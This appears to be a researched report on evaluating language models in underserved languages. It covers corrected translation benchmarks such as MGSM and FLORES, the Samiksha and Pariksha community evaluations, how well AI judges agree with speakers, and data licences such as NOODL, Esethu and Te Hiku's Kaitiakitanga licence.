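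Faulty tests can exaggerate the gap between English and other languages, even when correcting them doesn't change how models rank. On the original MGSM, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80% in French. Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and changed how their software read the answers, because it had misread numbers such as "2.000", the French way of writing two thousand. The scores rose to 99.6% and 98.4%, so nearly all of the gap had come from the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.2 points lower in Swahili than in English before the changes, and 0.4 points lower after them. These problems are easy for current models, so the result doesn't show that gaps on harder tasks would also disappear.

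### Correcting a translation test for four African languages

FLORES is a set of about 2,000 public English sentences that professionals have translated into more than 200 languages. Developers use it to test translation software by comparing the output with these reference translations. A mistake in a reference can therefore lower a good translation's score. The makers had reviewers score samples for quality and accepted only translations that reached 90 out of 100.

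In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers recheck the dataset's sentences. The volunteers, students and researchers with degrees in computing or linguistics, corrected 1,330 sentences. Several of the paper's authors belong to Masakhane.

| Language | Corrected in the development set (997 sentences) | Corrected in the test set (1,012 sentences) |
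|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63%) | 70 (7%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (7%) | 62 (6%) |
| Xitsonga | Not reported | 83 (8%) |
| isiZulu | 190 (19%) | 226 (22%) |

Some corrections fixed spelling or inconsistencies, such as three different words for January in isiZulu. Others fixed errors that changed the meaning. A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean birth implied that Nadia was both the baby and the patient. The Hausa text translated the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood literally, as a phrase about planned parents. The reviewers suspected that software had produced a significant part of the Hausa text, because several of its wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate.

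The two Hausa figures are puzzling because the same process produced both sets. The reviewers changed far fewer sentences in the test set but rewrote them more heavily, with about 40 edits per 100 words compared with 19 in the development set. They may have corrected small slips in the development set but only serious errors in the test set. If so, the counts partly reflect how strict the reviewers were.

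Abdulmumin and colleagues also compared the old and corrected sentences using BLEU. The scores ranged from 57 to 76 out of 100, so the edits were substantial. They did not rescore any translation system on the corrected text, so the effect on models' scores is unknown.

In *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025), four native speakers, each of a different language, checked 50 sentences apiece from the FLORES translation test set. They judged 34 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Some of the problems came from the English originals, which include terms such as motor racing's "pit stop" that have no widely accepted equivalent in Jinghpaw.

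The researchers then trained a translation model on Jinghpaw stories. For translation from English into Jinghpaw, its BLEU score rose from 17 to 24 on a separate set of everyday dialogues but fell from 11 to 2 on FLORES. A developer who relied on FLORES would have rejected the model that handled the dialogues better. The experiment doesn't show whether bad references or a difference in subject matter caused the drop on FLORES, and the stories and dialogues came from the same linguist's collections, which may have helped the trained model. Still, it shows that a test can rank the wrong model higher, whereas the errors that Thellmann and colleagues studied barely affected rankings.

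A test's reputation can be slow to change after corrections. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for judging translation measures in nine languages, cites careful validation by several native speakers as one reason for using FLORES. One of the nine languages is Japanese, in which Taguchi and colleagues' reviewer had found fault with 16 of 50 sentences.

### An earlier audit of training text

Doubts about data for underserved languages grew after an audit of the text that models learn from. Developers collect much of this text automatically from the web and use software to guess its language. For the audit, *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to examine samples from five large public collections, usually 100 lines per language. Many of the paper's authors belonged to Masakhane.

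They rated 205 samples, each from one language in one collection. Fifteen contained no usable text, and in 87, less than half of the text was usable. Much of the supposed Shona text in one collection was Kinyarwanda, and much of its supposed Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Developers had missed this partly because they judged collections as a whole. In mC4, a collection used to train Google's mT5 model, 93% of sentences were acceptable when larger languages counted for more, but only 72% were when all languages counted equally.

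Poor text may do less harm in training than in testing, where every item affects the score. Across 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between text quality and a model's translation scores, compared with 0.66 for the amount of text. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022) also found that quality had a minor effect on language understanding tasks in Basque, compared with factors such as subject matter. The comparison did not cover writing tasks, in which a model might reproduce the bad Basque in its training data.

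### Whose knowledge counts as correct?

A test item can be translated perfectly and still be a poor question for people who speak the language. One ARC question is about why Nevada gets so little rain, which has little to do with what Icelandic children learn. Ojastu and colleagues cite a check of WinoGrande in 11 African languages that found 20.6% of items culturally inappropriate. Replacing such items or using tests designed by communities might help where correcting the grammar would not.

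In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined this problem in two widely used evaluations. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 factual questions in English, each with one accepted answer. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers, and the researchers sampled 600 of its conversations.

The researchers found that 117 of SimpleQA's 128 questions about Colombia ask when a municipality was founded, and they traced all 117 to a single contributor. Outside Colombia, only 234 questions, or 5.4%, are about the Global South, a term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. About 99% of the web sources behind the answers were in English. A tally of countries would therefore make the test look broader than it is.

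The paper also scores each question for cultural narrowness, and this part is much weaker. The scale covers six features, such as reliance on English sources, a demand for one indisputable answer and the exclusion of oral knowledge. Each feature adds 0 to 2 points, and SimpleQA averaged 1.78 out of a worst possible 12.

An automated rule assigned these scores. Two people independently checked 52 questions, or 1.2% of the total, although the paper's limitations section gives the figure as 10%. Even after they discussed their differences, their agreement was worse than chance on two of the six features, with alphas of −0.24 and −0.40. An OpenAI model applying the same criteria to the 52 questions matched the automated scores for oral knowledge only a quarter of the time.

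Every SimpleQA question and Chatbot Arena prompt received 1 point for reliance on English sources, although nearly a quarter of the Chatbot Arena prompts were not in English. In the paper's main comparison, the researchers' own 50 questions, on subjects such as oral traditions, averaged 0.64, and they concluded that their scale could be used to identify a more inclusive test. But all 50 received 0 for reliance on English sources. Without that feature, SimpleQA's average falls to 0.78, so almost the entire difference between the two sets comes from that one point.

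The regional comparison also has an error. The researchers say they left out the Colombian questions, but their three groups still add up to all 4,326 questions. The scale can also penalise questions that would broaden the test. For example, a question about the year a Pakistani politician became speaker of the National Assembly got a 7, one of the highest scores. Zahra and colleagues show that SimpleQA draws on a narrow range of places and sources, but their scores are too unreliable to measure how narrow it is.

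### Speakers, linguists or any careful reader

The people who found faults in these tests usually spoke the language, had relevant training and read the items one by one. Any of these could explain their success, and each would require a different remedy.

People can notice some faults without knowing the language, such as the same word appearing 399 times in Icelandic text. In the audit of web text, Kreutzer and colleagues asked people who did not know a language to use dictionaries and web searches to repeat the labelling done by people who did. For text in a single language, the two groups' labels matched in 98% of cases. For pairs of sentences that were supposed to be translations of each other, the match fell to 66%, or 79% if they only had to separate correct pairs from all others. For Turkish, even this simpler judgement matched only 64% of the time.

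Software can find some faults too. Peter and colleagues looked for mathematics problems that most strong models failed, and had Gemini retranslate them. This method would work less well in a language that models handle badly, such as Jinghpaw, because models might also fail questions that have no faults. The method also misses flawed questions that models still solve. The researchers found the "Thursday" error only by reading the question themselves.

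Close reading also turns up faults in English tests. While translating WinoGrande's 1,767 items into Estonian, the team found 89 English originals that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English mathematics questions. Many English speakers had already used both tests, so speaking a language helps little if nobody reads the items carefully.

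Finding faults in meaning requires knowing the language. Someone who doesn't know Icelandic would probably accept *kalkúnn* as the name of a country, and could not tell that a ScaLA sentence was still correct after a word was removed.

The value of linguistic training is harder to judge, because most of the reviewers had some. All three Icelandic raters did, and translation specialists produced the Estonian test. Taguchi and colleagues' Asante Twi reviewer had studied biology, and their Jinghpaw reviewer had studied education. Both found many errors, so a linguistics degree does not seem necessary, although both had a university education and translation experience. The checkers for *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), a Burmese benchmark, were mostly university students who spoke the language. Three of them judged each translated item against set criteria, and native speakers revised any item on which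 the three did not fully agree.

Work by speakers without such training or instructions can be uneven. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) collected translations from volunteers who spoke Piedmontese, a language of north-western Italy. Some summarised lists or left out details, and the volunteers used accents inconsistently. Other speakers could not judge a written test because they cannot read their own language. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed point out in *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) that many educated Africans cannot read or write their own languages, because their schools taught in English, French, Portuguese or a larger African language. These speakers could still judge recordings.

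Reviewers' instructions also matter. Before the Icelandic study, crowd workers who were told to ignore whether a question could be answered had rated the fluency of 150 MultiWikiQA questions at 2.68 out of 3. The linguists later checked the answers as well and found fewer than half of the items valid. Trained speakers can disagree even with the same instructions. Two researchers answered every item in the Estonian test and marked those that had no clear answer. One marked 22 items and the other 106, with only eight in common.

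None of these studies gave the same items to untrained speakers, trained speakers and careful readers who do not know the language, so none shows how much knowing the language, training and careful reading each contribute. Still, the evidence suggests that it makes sense for developers to remove empty, repeated and mislabelled items themselves before involving speakers, so that qualified speakers can spend their scarce time on questions of meaning.

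## Can communities choose what is tested, and can AI judges replace them?

The Icelandic and African reviewers checked tests that others had designed. In Samiksha, an Indian project for evaluating chatbots, speakers write the questions as well. Three organisations run it: Karya, an Indian data company that recruits workers from rural and poor communities; the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants the public to have more say over AI; and Microsoft Research India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's pilot, which ran from June to August 2025 and covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

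The pilot also compared speakers' ratings with those of AI judges, language models that score other models' answers in place of a person. AI judges are fast and cheap, so developers could use them where few qualified speakers are available, as long as the judges' scores reflect what speakers think.

### The three phases of the pilot

The partners first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health with local communities, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The researchers asked what people want to know about their health and what a safe, useful answer looks like. They drew up eight topics from their notes, including maternal health, chronic conditions and care for older people, and added a ninth for everything else.

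In the second phase, 15 data workers, five for each language, wrote about 50 questions each. Data workers are people paid to write, record, label or rate material for AI systems. Coordinators asked for questions the workers would really ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and discouraged any that were vague or sounded like a textbook. This produced 270 questions per language, 810 in all.

The workers also localised 260 English questions from a chatbot's logs into each language, which made another 780. These were harder to use because many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone, and people without medical training struggled with phrases such as "how to take the shadow pill". The researchers left all 780 out of the scoring.

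Three models then answered the 810 original questions: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Twenty-three speakers, 12 of whom had also worked on the questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. For each criterion they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recorded a spoken reason. They also compared pairs of answers and picked the one they preferred in each. The researchers did not write an answer key, because it would have taken experts a lot of time and many questions had no single correct answer.

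### Questions that a medical exam would miss

MedMCQA-Indic, a translated set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, tests facts a doctor should know. Samiksha's workers often described situations where facts were only part of the problem. In one Hindi question, older women at home say that a baby should be breastfed straight after birth, but the hospital doctors prevent it, and the writer asks what the family should do. An exam question about when breastfeeding should begin would not show whether a model can help the family find out why the doctors object.

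In a Malayalam question, a woman who had a Caesarean six years ago says everyone is telling her it is time for another child, and she would like a vaginal birth this time. The right advice depends on details she does not give, such as the reason for the first operation. In a Kannada question, a person with diabetes who does not feel like taking tablets asks how to control the disease without them. A model could easily go along with this and list some diets, even though stopping the tablets might be dangerous.

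The questions are not a representative sample of what people ask. The coordinators' examples influenced the workers, and one about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. Questions written for the project also tended to be less urgent than those people ask when someone is ill, so Hamna and colleagues suggest adding questions from chatbot logs and online forums.

### Who decided what

The five organisations were unpaid and had time for a few hour-long conversations, but not for writing model answers or scoring. Their advice shaped the topics and criteria, though the researchers had to reconcile conflicting advice. For example, one organisation favoured reassuring, slightly optimistic answers, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations also said that a good answer should start by asking for missing details, but the pilot tested single replies rather than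 conversations, and none of its four criteria specifically rewarded a model for asking.

The workers chose their own questions within the topics and could skip a topic. They earned 10 rupees per question and 20 rupees per rating task. The 15 who wrote the questions were between 19 and 36 years old, 14 of them had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Their questions may differ considerably from those of an older farmer who left school early. The organisations work with such people, but their representatives told the researchers that their own impressions could not replace what users would say.

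The partners chose the subject, languages, models, final criteria and which questions to score. On the five-level scale that Olewale and colleagues used for the Hula project, the speakers' role is closest to level 2, in which a community supplies data or feedback and others plan and control the work. Speakers still had much more influence over the content than they have over a test translated from English.

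### Model rankings and the AI judges' scores

Speakers gave Qwen3 the highest average score in 2025, with Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. Two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sarvam-M itself, produced broadly the same order when they scored answers one at a time. In the paired comparisons, Llama came last with every judge. Speakers preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. The researchers had included Sarvam-M as a judge partly to see whether it would favour its own answers, but it also preferred Qwen3.

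Agreement about individual answers was much weaker. Speakers' scores correlated at about 0.13 with those of either AI judge, while the two AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one set that the other can account for, which is under 2% for 0.13 and 16% for 0.40.

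If the scores follow bell curves, a speaker and an AI judge would score the same one of two randomly chosen answers higher about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The two AI judges would do so about 63% of the time.

Model rankings can still match because averaging over hundreds of answers cancels out much of the disagreement about individual answers. A developer could have used either AI judge to find the weakest of these three models, but would have learned very little about which answers speakers found poor.

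### What else could explain the low correlation?

Hamna and colleagues conclude that AI judges cannot replace human evaluators in settings like this one. Their statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the low correlation but do not rule out other causes.

One possibility is that the scores were bunched at the top. The AI judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and when most answers get the same mark, there are few differences left to compare. Relative to the average, speakers' scores varied four to seven times as much as the judges' did. But *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues), an account of the project's later expansion, reports that speakers in the pilot also usually gave the top rating for relevance and completeness.

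*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on the pilot's data. Stretching the AI judges' scores to match the spread of the speakers' scores made almost no difference, although stretching cannot restore distinctions that a judge never made. Better evidence comes from three models trained on speakers' ratings. After training, their scores were as spread out as the speakers', but their average correlation with speakers rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Bunching therefore explains little of the gap.

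Speakers may also have disagreed among themselves, in which case no judge could match all of them. The pilot cannot settle this because its released ratings do not show who gave which score. A simple model gives an idea of how large the disagreement would have to be. Suppose that everyone, human or AI, is trying to measure the same quality and that each adds some random error. Then:

correlation between a speaker and an AI judge = √(correlation between two speakers × correlation between two AI judges)

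The pilot's figures of 0.13 and 0.40 would fit only if the correlation between two speakers' ratings were about 0.04. Their ratings would then be almost unrelated, even though they spoke the same language and followed the same guidelines.

### Pariksha and disagreement among speakers

An earlier project, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), did measure how well speakers agree. It collected about 90,000 ratings of 30 models in ten Indian languages, with three people judging each item. Karya paid them 10 rupees per item, and each item took about five minutes. Native speakers wrote a separate set of 20 prompts for each language, half of them about local culture. One Kannada prompt was about why film actors become prominent in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka.

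When people chose between two answers, they agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.54, and GPT-4 agreed with them almost as well, at 0.49. When they scored single answers, agreement among people was 0.49, but GPT-4's agreement with them was only 0.31, and it fell to 0.24 on cultural prompts. When people had found invented content in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

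These comparisons make GPT-4 look somewhat better than it should, because the researchers compared it with the combined verdict of three people, which is steadier than any one person's. Mukherjee and colleagues corrected for this by comparing individuals with individuals, using five AI judges and 1,182 Pariksha answers in eight languages. The last column of the table uses the formula above to show the correlation we would expect if people and AI judges were measuring the same thing.

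| What they scored | Two people | Two AI judges | A person and an AI judge | Expected if measuring the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

People disagreed considerably, but not nearly enough to produce a figure like 0.04. On invented content and language, the AI judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but much less with people. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the speakers'. The gap in agreement was smaller for task quality, which Mukherjee and colleagues treat as the one measure a judge can check against the instructions. It also varied by language, from a large gap in Bengali to almost none in Telugu.

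### Lay ratings of medical accuracy

The pilot's raters were not medical experts, and they said accuracy was hard to judge even as a general impression. Some may have given high marks to fluent but dangerous advice. An AI judge that gave the same advice low marks would then have correlated poorly with the speakers because its scores were more accurate. No panel of doctors scored the answers, so the pilot cannot show how often this happened.

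The speakers' lack of medical knowledge probably does not explain most of their disagreement with the AI judges. If it did, the two groups should have agreed least on accuracy, but they agreed most on it, with correlations of 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Sarvam-M. Agreement was lowest on helpfulness, at 0.09 and 0.02, and users are well placed to say whether an answer helps them. The use of lay raters is still a good reason not to treat the pilot's scores as a measure of medical safety.

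### The larger Samiksha

The partners have since expanded Samiksha beyond health to law, education and finance. Bhat and colleagues report 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English, while Karya gives the total as over 20,000. Fourteen organisations, again unpaid, advised on the topics, and speakers supplied about 150,000 ratings. The partners replaced the question about accuracy with one about whether the speaker would trust the answer, and added one about local knowledge.

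The ratings and workshops revealed problems that a translated exam would probably miss. Bengali is spoken in both India and Bangladesh, and some answers to Indian users recommended Bangladeshi payment apps or cited Bangladeshi labour law. The researchers had not given the models the users' locations, which partly explains these errors. An organisation from Nagaland, in India's north-east, noted that the models recommended digital and AI courses, while young people there generally hope to move to a city and train for beauty and spa work.

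The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* illustrates the aim with a woman who tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. The suggested alternatives use her mixture of languages, offer a confidential women's helpline, and explain that a court can, without jailing her husband, order him not to harm her.

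In the expansion, four AI judges together ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first, but speakers who scored single answers ranked it last of 14 models. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and interpret it as a fundamental disagreement between people and AI judges. But speakers who compared answers side by side ranked GPT-5 second overall, and first in Kannada and Telugu, so the two kinds of human rating also conflict.

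The scoring method may be part of the reason. For content and language, speakers ticked any problems they saw, and an answer scored 3 with no problems, 2 with one and 1 with two or more. GPT-5's answers were often wordy and full of jargon, and a long answer could lose points for that but still be more useful than a short one. The scores were also close, with only a quarter of a point between first and last place.

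Across all the models, the rankings by speakers and AI judges had a Kendall's tau of 0.27, which means that they put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order. In Pariksha, they had agreed on more than 80% of pairs. Pariksha included several weak models with little training in Indian languages, which are easy to place at the bottom, so the lower agreement here does not necessarily mean that AI judges have got worse.

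### The annotation scarcity paradox

Developers produce models faster than qualified speakers can check them, a gap Marivate calls the "annotation scarcity paradox". Earlier systems produced labels or short translations, which software could roughly score, but today's models write open-ended text that takes people longer to judge.

Marivate argues that faster methods alone will not solve the problem, which is also about who has the power and money to evaluate. Researchers often ask communities for intensive work without adequate pay or any say over the resulting models, and agreeing on fairer terms takes time. Marivate also wants test designers to record disagreement between speakers rather than average it away, because it can reflect real differences of dialect or opinion. The argument rests on a selective literature review, mostly about Africa, and includes no estimate of how many evaluators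 exist or are needed.

Samiksha suggests that a language can have enough general raters but too few experts. Karya found enough speakers for 150,000 ratings in languages with millions of speakers, but people who could judge medical advice in Kannada and had time to do so were much harder to find. A small language such as Hula or Jinghpaw may lack both general raters and experts.

### Can better AI judges fill the gap?

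Newer models have not solved the problem so far. On the pilot's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.12 with speakers, about the same as GPT-4o's in the original study, although the two calculations differ slightly. The best result, 0.18, came from a version of Sarvam-M that the researchers had trained on speakers' ratings and then showed further rated examples as it worked. In the larger Samiksha, such examples brought Sarvam-M's ranking of models much closer to the speakers' ranking, and GPT-5 dropped from first place to sixth in Sarvam-M's ranking. The method can extend speakers' work, but it still needs new human ratings for each language and subject.

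Averaging several AI judges helps more than Mukherjee and colleagues suggest in their conclusions. They report their results as angles, and the cosine of each angle is a correlation. The table uses these correlations to show how closely AI judges, and a third person, matched the average of two people's scores in Pariksha.

| What they scored | One AI judge | Average of five AI judges | A third person |
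|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Invented content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Mukherjee and colleagues project that even an unlimited number of these judges would fall short of one person, though only by about 0.01 on invented content and 0.03 on language. A more serious limit is that the AI judges share a standard, so adding more of them does not correct what they all miss, whereas adding more speakers brings the average closer to what speakers in general think. The panel was also tested only on Pariksha's data. In the pilot, where the AI judges agreed with speakers much less, their combined scores explained essentially none of the variation in speakers' scores.

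Hamna and colleagues propose a mixed system in which AI judges sort large numbers of answers and people check the most important or risky ones. This would work poorly if the AI judges chose which health answers people reviewed. If speakers reviewed the fifth of answers that an AI judge scored lowest, they would find only about 25% of the answers they would put in the bottom fifth themselves, compared with 20% if they picked at random. This estimate assumes bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.13 between the judge's scores and the speakers'. Sorting by an AI judge makes more sense for checks such as whether an answer follows the instructions.

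All four Indian studies share at least one author, Sunayana Sitaram of Microsoft Research, and several use the same data. They cover some of India's largest languages, and AI judges may do worse in languages with far less text to learn from.

### Choosing fewer items and sharing evaluators

Another remedy that Marivate discusses is to have people rate only the most informative items. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how useful each item is. In a common version, the probability that a model answers correctly is:

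P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. An item's information is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. An item with a = 2 that a model gets right half the time provides about 44 times as much information as one with a = 0.5 that it gets right 90% of the time. A test could therefore drop many items and still rank models almost as well.

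Estimating a and b requires many rated answers, which Marivate notes the most underserved languages do not have. The method also favours items that separate models, and these are not always the items that matter most to a community. In the larger Samiksha, speakers judged both answers bad in 24% of all comparisons and 39% of those in Tamil. A question that every model fails is little help in identifying the best model, but the failure could lead a health organisation not to deploy any of them.

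Projects can also spread the work over more people. Aya, a project that Marivate cites, had contributors from over 100 countries write training data in 65 languages. Marivate warns that volunteers in such projects tire and drop out, and that emigrants and people with good internet access may be overrepresented. Paying a standing group of workers, as Karya does, makes it easier to keep people, but a project that uses the same group to write questions and rate answers includes fewer kinds of speakers.

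Sharing experts is harder. For the larger Samiksha, 11 experts from six organisations discussed a small selection of answers in online workshops. The health experts warned that a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because people who are afraid of a diagnosis may use them as a reason to delay. The groups worked mainly with English questions and answers, which limited what they could say about wording in Indian languages. The partners plan to include more answers in those languages and let experts use their preferred language.

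## What terms do community data licences set?

Dataset makers often hold copyright or other rights in their data, which lets them license it. Standard open licences give everyone permission in advance and on equal terms. The best known come from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. Makers can use its CC0 tool to give up all their rights as far as the law allows, while CC BY requires users to credit the source. Makers can also add a share-alike condition (SA), under which anyone who publishes a modified version must use the same licence, or a non-commercial condition (NC), which rules out business use.

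The terms of licences written by Māori and African groups depend on who the user is or what the user plans to do.

### The case against equal terms

In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) agree with Rajab and colleagues that equal terms favour the firms with the most money and computing power. The two legal scholars, who work in South Africa and Kenya, led the drafting of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL).

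Okorie and Omino illustrate the problem of extraction with a story about four African researchers who build labelled data in 20 languages. Their funder releases the data under CC0. A global technology company uses it to make a translation tool, then charges more for the tool than local schools and start-ups can afford. The story is based on years of conversations with African researchers, so it helps explain how extraction could happen but doesn't show how often it does.

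In *NOODL*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Tarkowski (2026) adds that a large company can combine open recordings with its own data and start selling before a local firm has raised the money to begin. The local firm may have no market left by the time it is ready.

A non-commercial licence would stop the large company from using the data commercially, but it would also stop African start-ups. Dataset owners can get around this by selling or granting exceptions. For example, NaijaVoices, a Nigerian speech-data community, offers *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages* under a standard non-commercial licence and invites businesses to ask for a waiver. But each exception has to be negotiated separately, and Okorie and Omino wanted a single document that would cover every kind of user.

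Okorie and Omino draw their legal reasoning from a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court on copyright and blind readers. The court held that the law could not require permission for accessible copies as though blind and sighted readers were in the same position. Okorie and Omino apply this to datasets, where they think better-equipped users should accept extra conditions. The comparison is limited, because removing the need for permission gives blind readers access to books, whereas charging a Californian company helps a researcher in Nairobi only if the company pays and some of the benefit reaches Nairobi.

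Many dataset makers cannot choose their licence because their funders require CC BY or CC0. Creative Commons has worked with major funders to make these requirements uniform. Its post *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) acknowledges that CC licences cannot prevent extraction once material is open. The post asks whether Creative Commons should also support licences written by communities, but does not commit the organisation to doing so. It followed discussions with Okorie, Omino and Vukosi Marivate.

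### The case for open licences

Some advocates of openness told the drafters of NOODL that the licence would enclose a commons by restricting something everyone should be able to use. Open data is valuable partly because a student, a charity or a small company can use it without asking permission. Once some users have to negotiate, the owner decides who can use the data.

Tarkowski replies that NOODL is still an open licence with added conditions, and that free software has needed similar fixes. Programmers wrote the Affero General Public License because companies were running modified free software on their own servers without sharing their changes. But that licence sets the same terms for every user, so it is a weaker precedent for terms that vary by country.

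Extra conditions also take time to meet. A company must find the owner, agree on a benefit and keep records, and the owner needs staff to handle requests. African researchers face some of these difficulties too. For example, a team might want to merge Dholuo recordings under NOODL with isiXhosa recordings under Esethu, another African licence, but each licence requires modified versions to carry its own terms. Okorie and Omino accept that more licences mean more confusion, and call for tools to check which ones are compatible.

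Restrictions might also leave a language out of widely used models. A developer collecting speech in hundreds of languages can easily add an openly licensed dataset, but may skip one that needs a separate contract. This risk is plausible, though nobody has shown how often it happens. Speakers could miss out on useful technology even if the licence protects them as suppliers of data. Tarkowski notes that commercial products reach African users much sooner than local ones and treats this as a threat to local firms, but a Dholuo speaker who wants to dictate a message might be glad to have the product.

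Conditional licences can make more data available, because some datasets would otherwise not be released at all. Rajab and colleagues cite a project that translated more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian language variety, and then withheld the dataset because no existing licence would have benefited the people who made it.

### Kaitiakitanga and the guardian's permission

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, also builds language software. Its Kaitiakitanga licence has several short versions for different tools. *Kaitiaki* is a Māori word close to "guardian", and the licence treats Te Hiku as the guardian of data and of anything built from it.

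Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers a service that lets other software send in speech or text for processing. Its main terms are:

- **Guardianship.** Te Hiku remains guardian of the service. The licence's protection extends to models trained on the data and tools made from those models.
- **Permission.** Te Hiku may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori values and *tikanga*, or customs and protocols.
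- **Barred uses.** These include surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori language data, according to Kukutai (2024).
- **Users' own data.** People who submit recordings remain their guardians and may choose to share them to improve the service.

Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers a tool that processes uploaded recordings. It bars anyone from using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models, and Te Hiku grants access "as we deem fit". The version for Rongo, a pronunciation app, differs in making Te Hiku Media the guardian of recordings that learners share.

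Te Hiku explains in the licence that many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, and that simply opening its data would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally". It also calls the licence a work in progress that will change over time. Te Hiku can therefore respond to unexpected uses, but businesses have little certainty about what they will be allowed to do in five years. The licence texts set no price and do not distinguish between users by country.

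Te Hiku holds copyright in the licence's wording and requires other groups to get approval before using it. A New Zealand government lab has this approval and, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, uses the licence by default for content based on Māori knowledge.

### NOODL and the user's country

Okorie, Omino and their colleagues launched NOODL, a standard licence that any dataset owner can apply, at the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar in September 2024. It divides users by country. Under the licence, a country is "developing" if the World Bank does not class it as high-income.

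CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* explains the licence (NOODL) section by section. CIPIT, Strathmore University's centre for intellectual property and technology law, helped draft it. Users in developing countries may use, modify and share the data without payment. They must credit the source and license modified versions under NOODL or a compatible licence with similar terms. They may share freely within developing countries, but must check where a recipient is before sending data elsewhere. A Kenyan researcher therefore could not post a modified dataset on a public website for anyone to download.

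Users in high-income countries have the same duties and must also provide a benefit before they start. The dataset's owner chooses the benefit. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, staff time or an equal part in the resulting project. In their story about the translation tool, the researchers could have asked for free access for local schools.

A user who breaks the terms loses all rights under the licence, but regains them by correcting the breach within 30 days. If a country becomes high-income, its users have five years to comply before they become liable. The owner gives no guarantee that the data are accurate. The drafters also offer a "split sheet", on which contributors can record who did what and agree at the start on each person's percentage share.

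The rules on sales are less clear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside those countries, so they cannot sell products to their own community. CIPIT describes the same limit. On this reading, a Kenyan firm could sell a Dholuo dictation app in London but not in Kisumu, a Dholuo-speaking city, which would be a strange result for a licence meant to help African start-ups. Tarkowski, however, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text and sees the benefits owed by richer users as the licence's main effect. A start-up would be wise to get the dataset owner's written agreement before selling at home.

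### Esethu and the fee for foreign companies

The Esethu licence comes from Lelapa AI, the South African start-up that Marivate co-founded, and its partners. It divides users by purpose and, for businesses, by whether they are African. Its first dataset contains 10 hours of isiXhosa speech by four women and four men reading from a government magazine. The makers describe the readers' pay as fair but do not state the amount.

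Anyone in the world may use the dataset for free for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA. Businesses need a separate commercial licence, which the owners "may" grant. African businesses must also request one, but they pay no fee.

A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. Rajab and colleagues included the second condition so that Africans living abroad could benefit.

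Under the published extracts of the commercial agreement, all proceeds go to one of the two parties, which must spend them on new datasets in isiXhosa or, if both parties agree, in another African language. Speakers therefore benefit mainly through paid recording work and whatever technology others build from the data. Under the framework, ownership is to remain with the language community, but the extracts leave the decisions to the two parties and give no role to an elected or traditional body of isiXhosa speakers.

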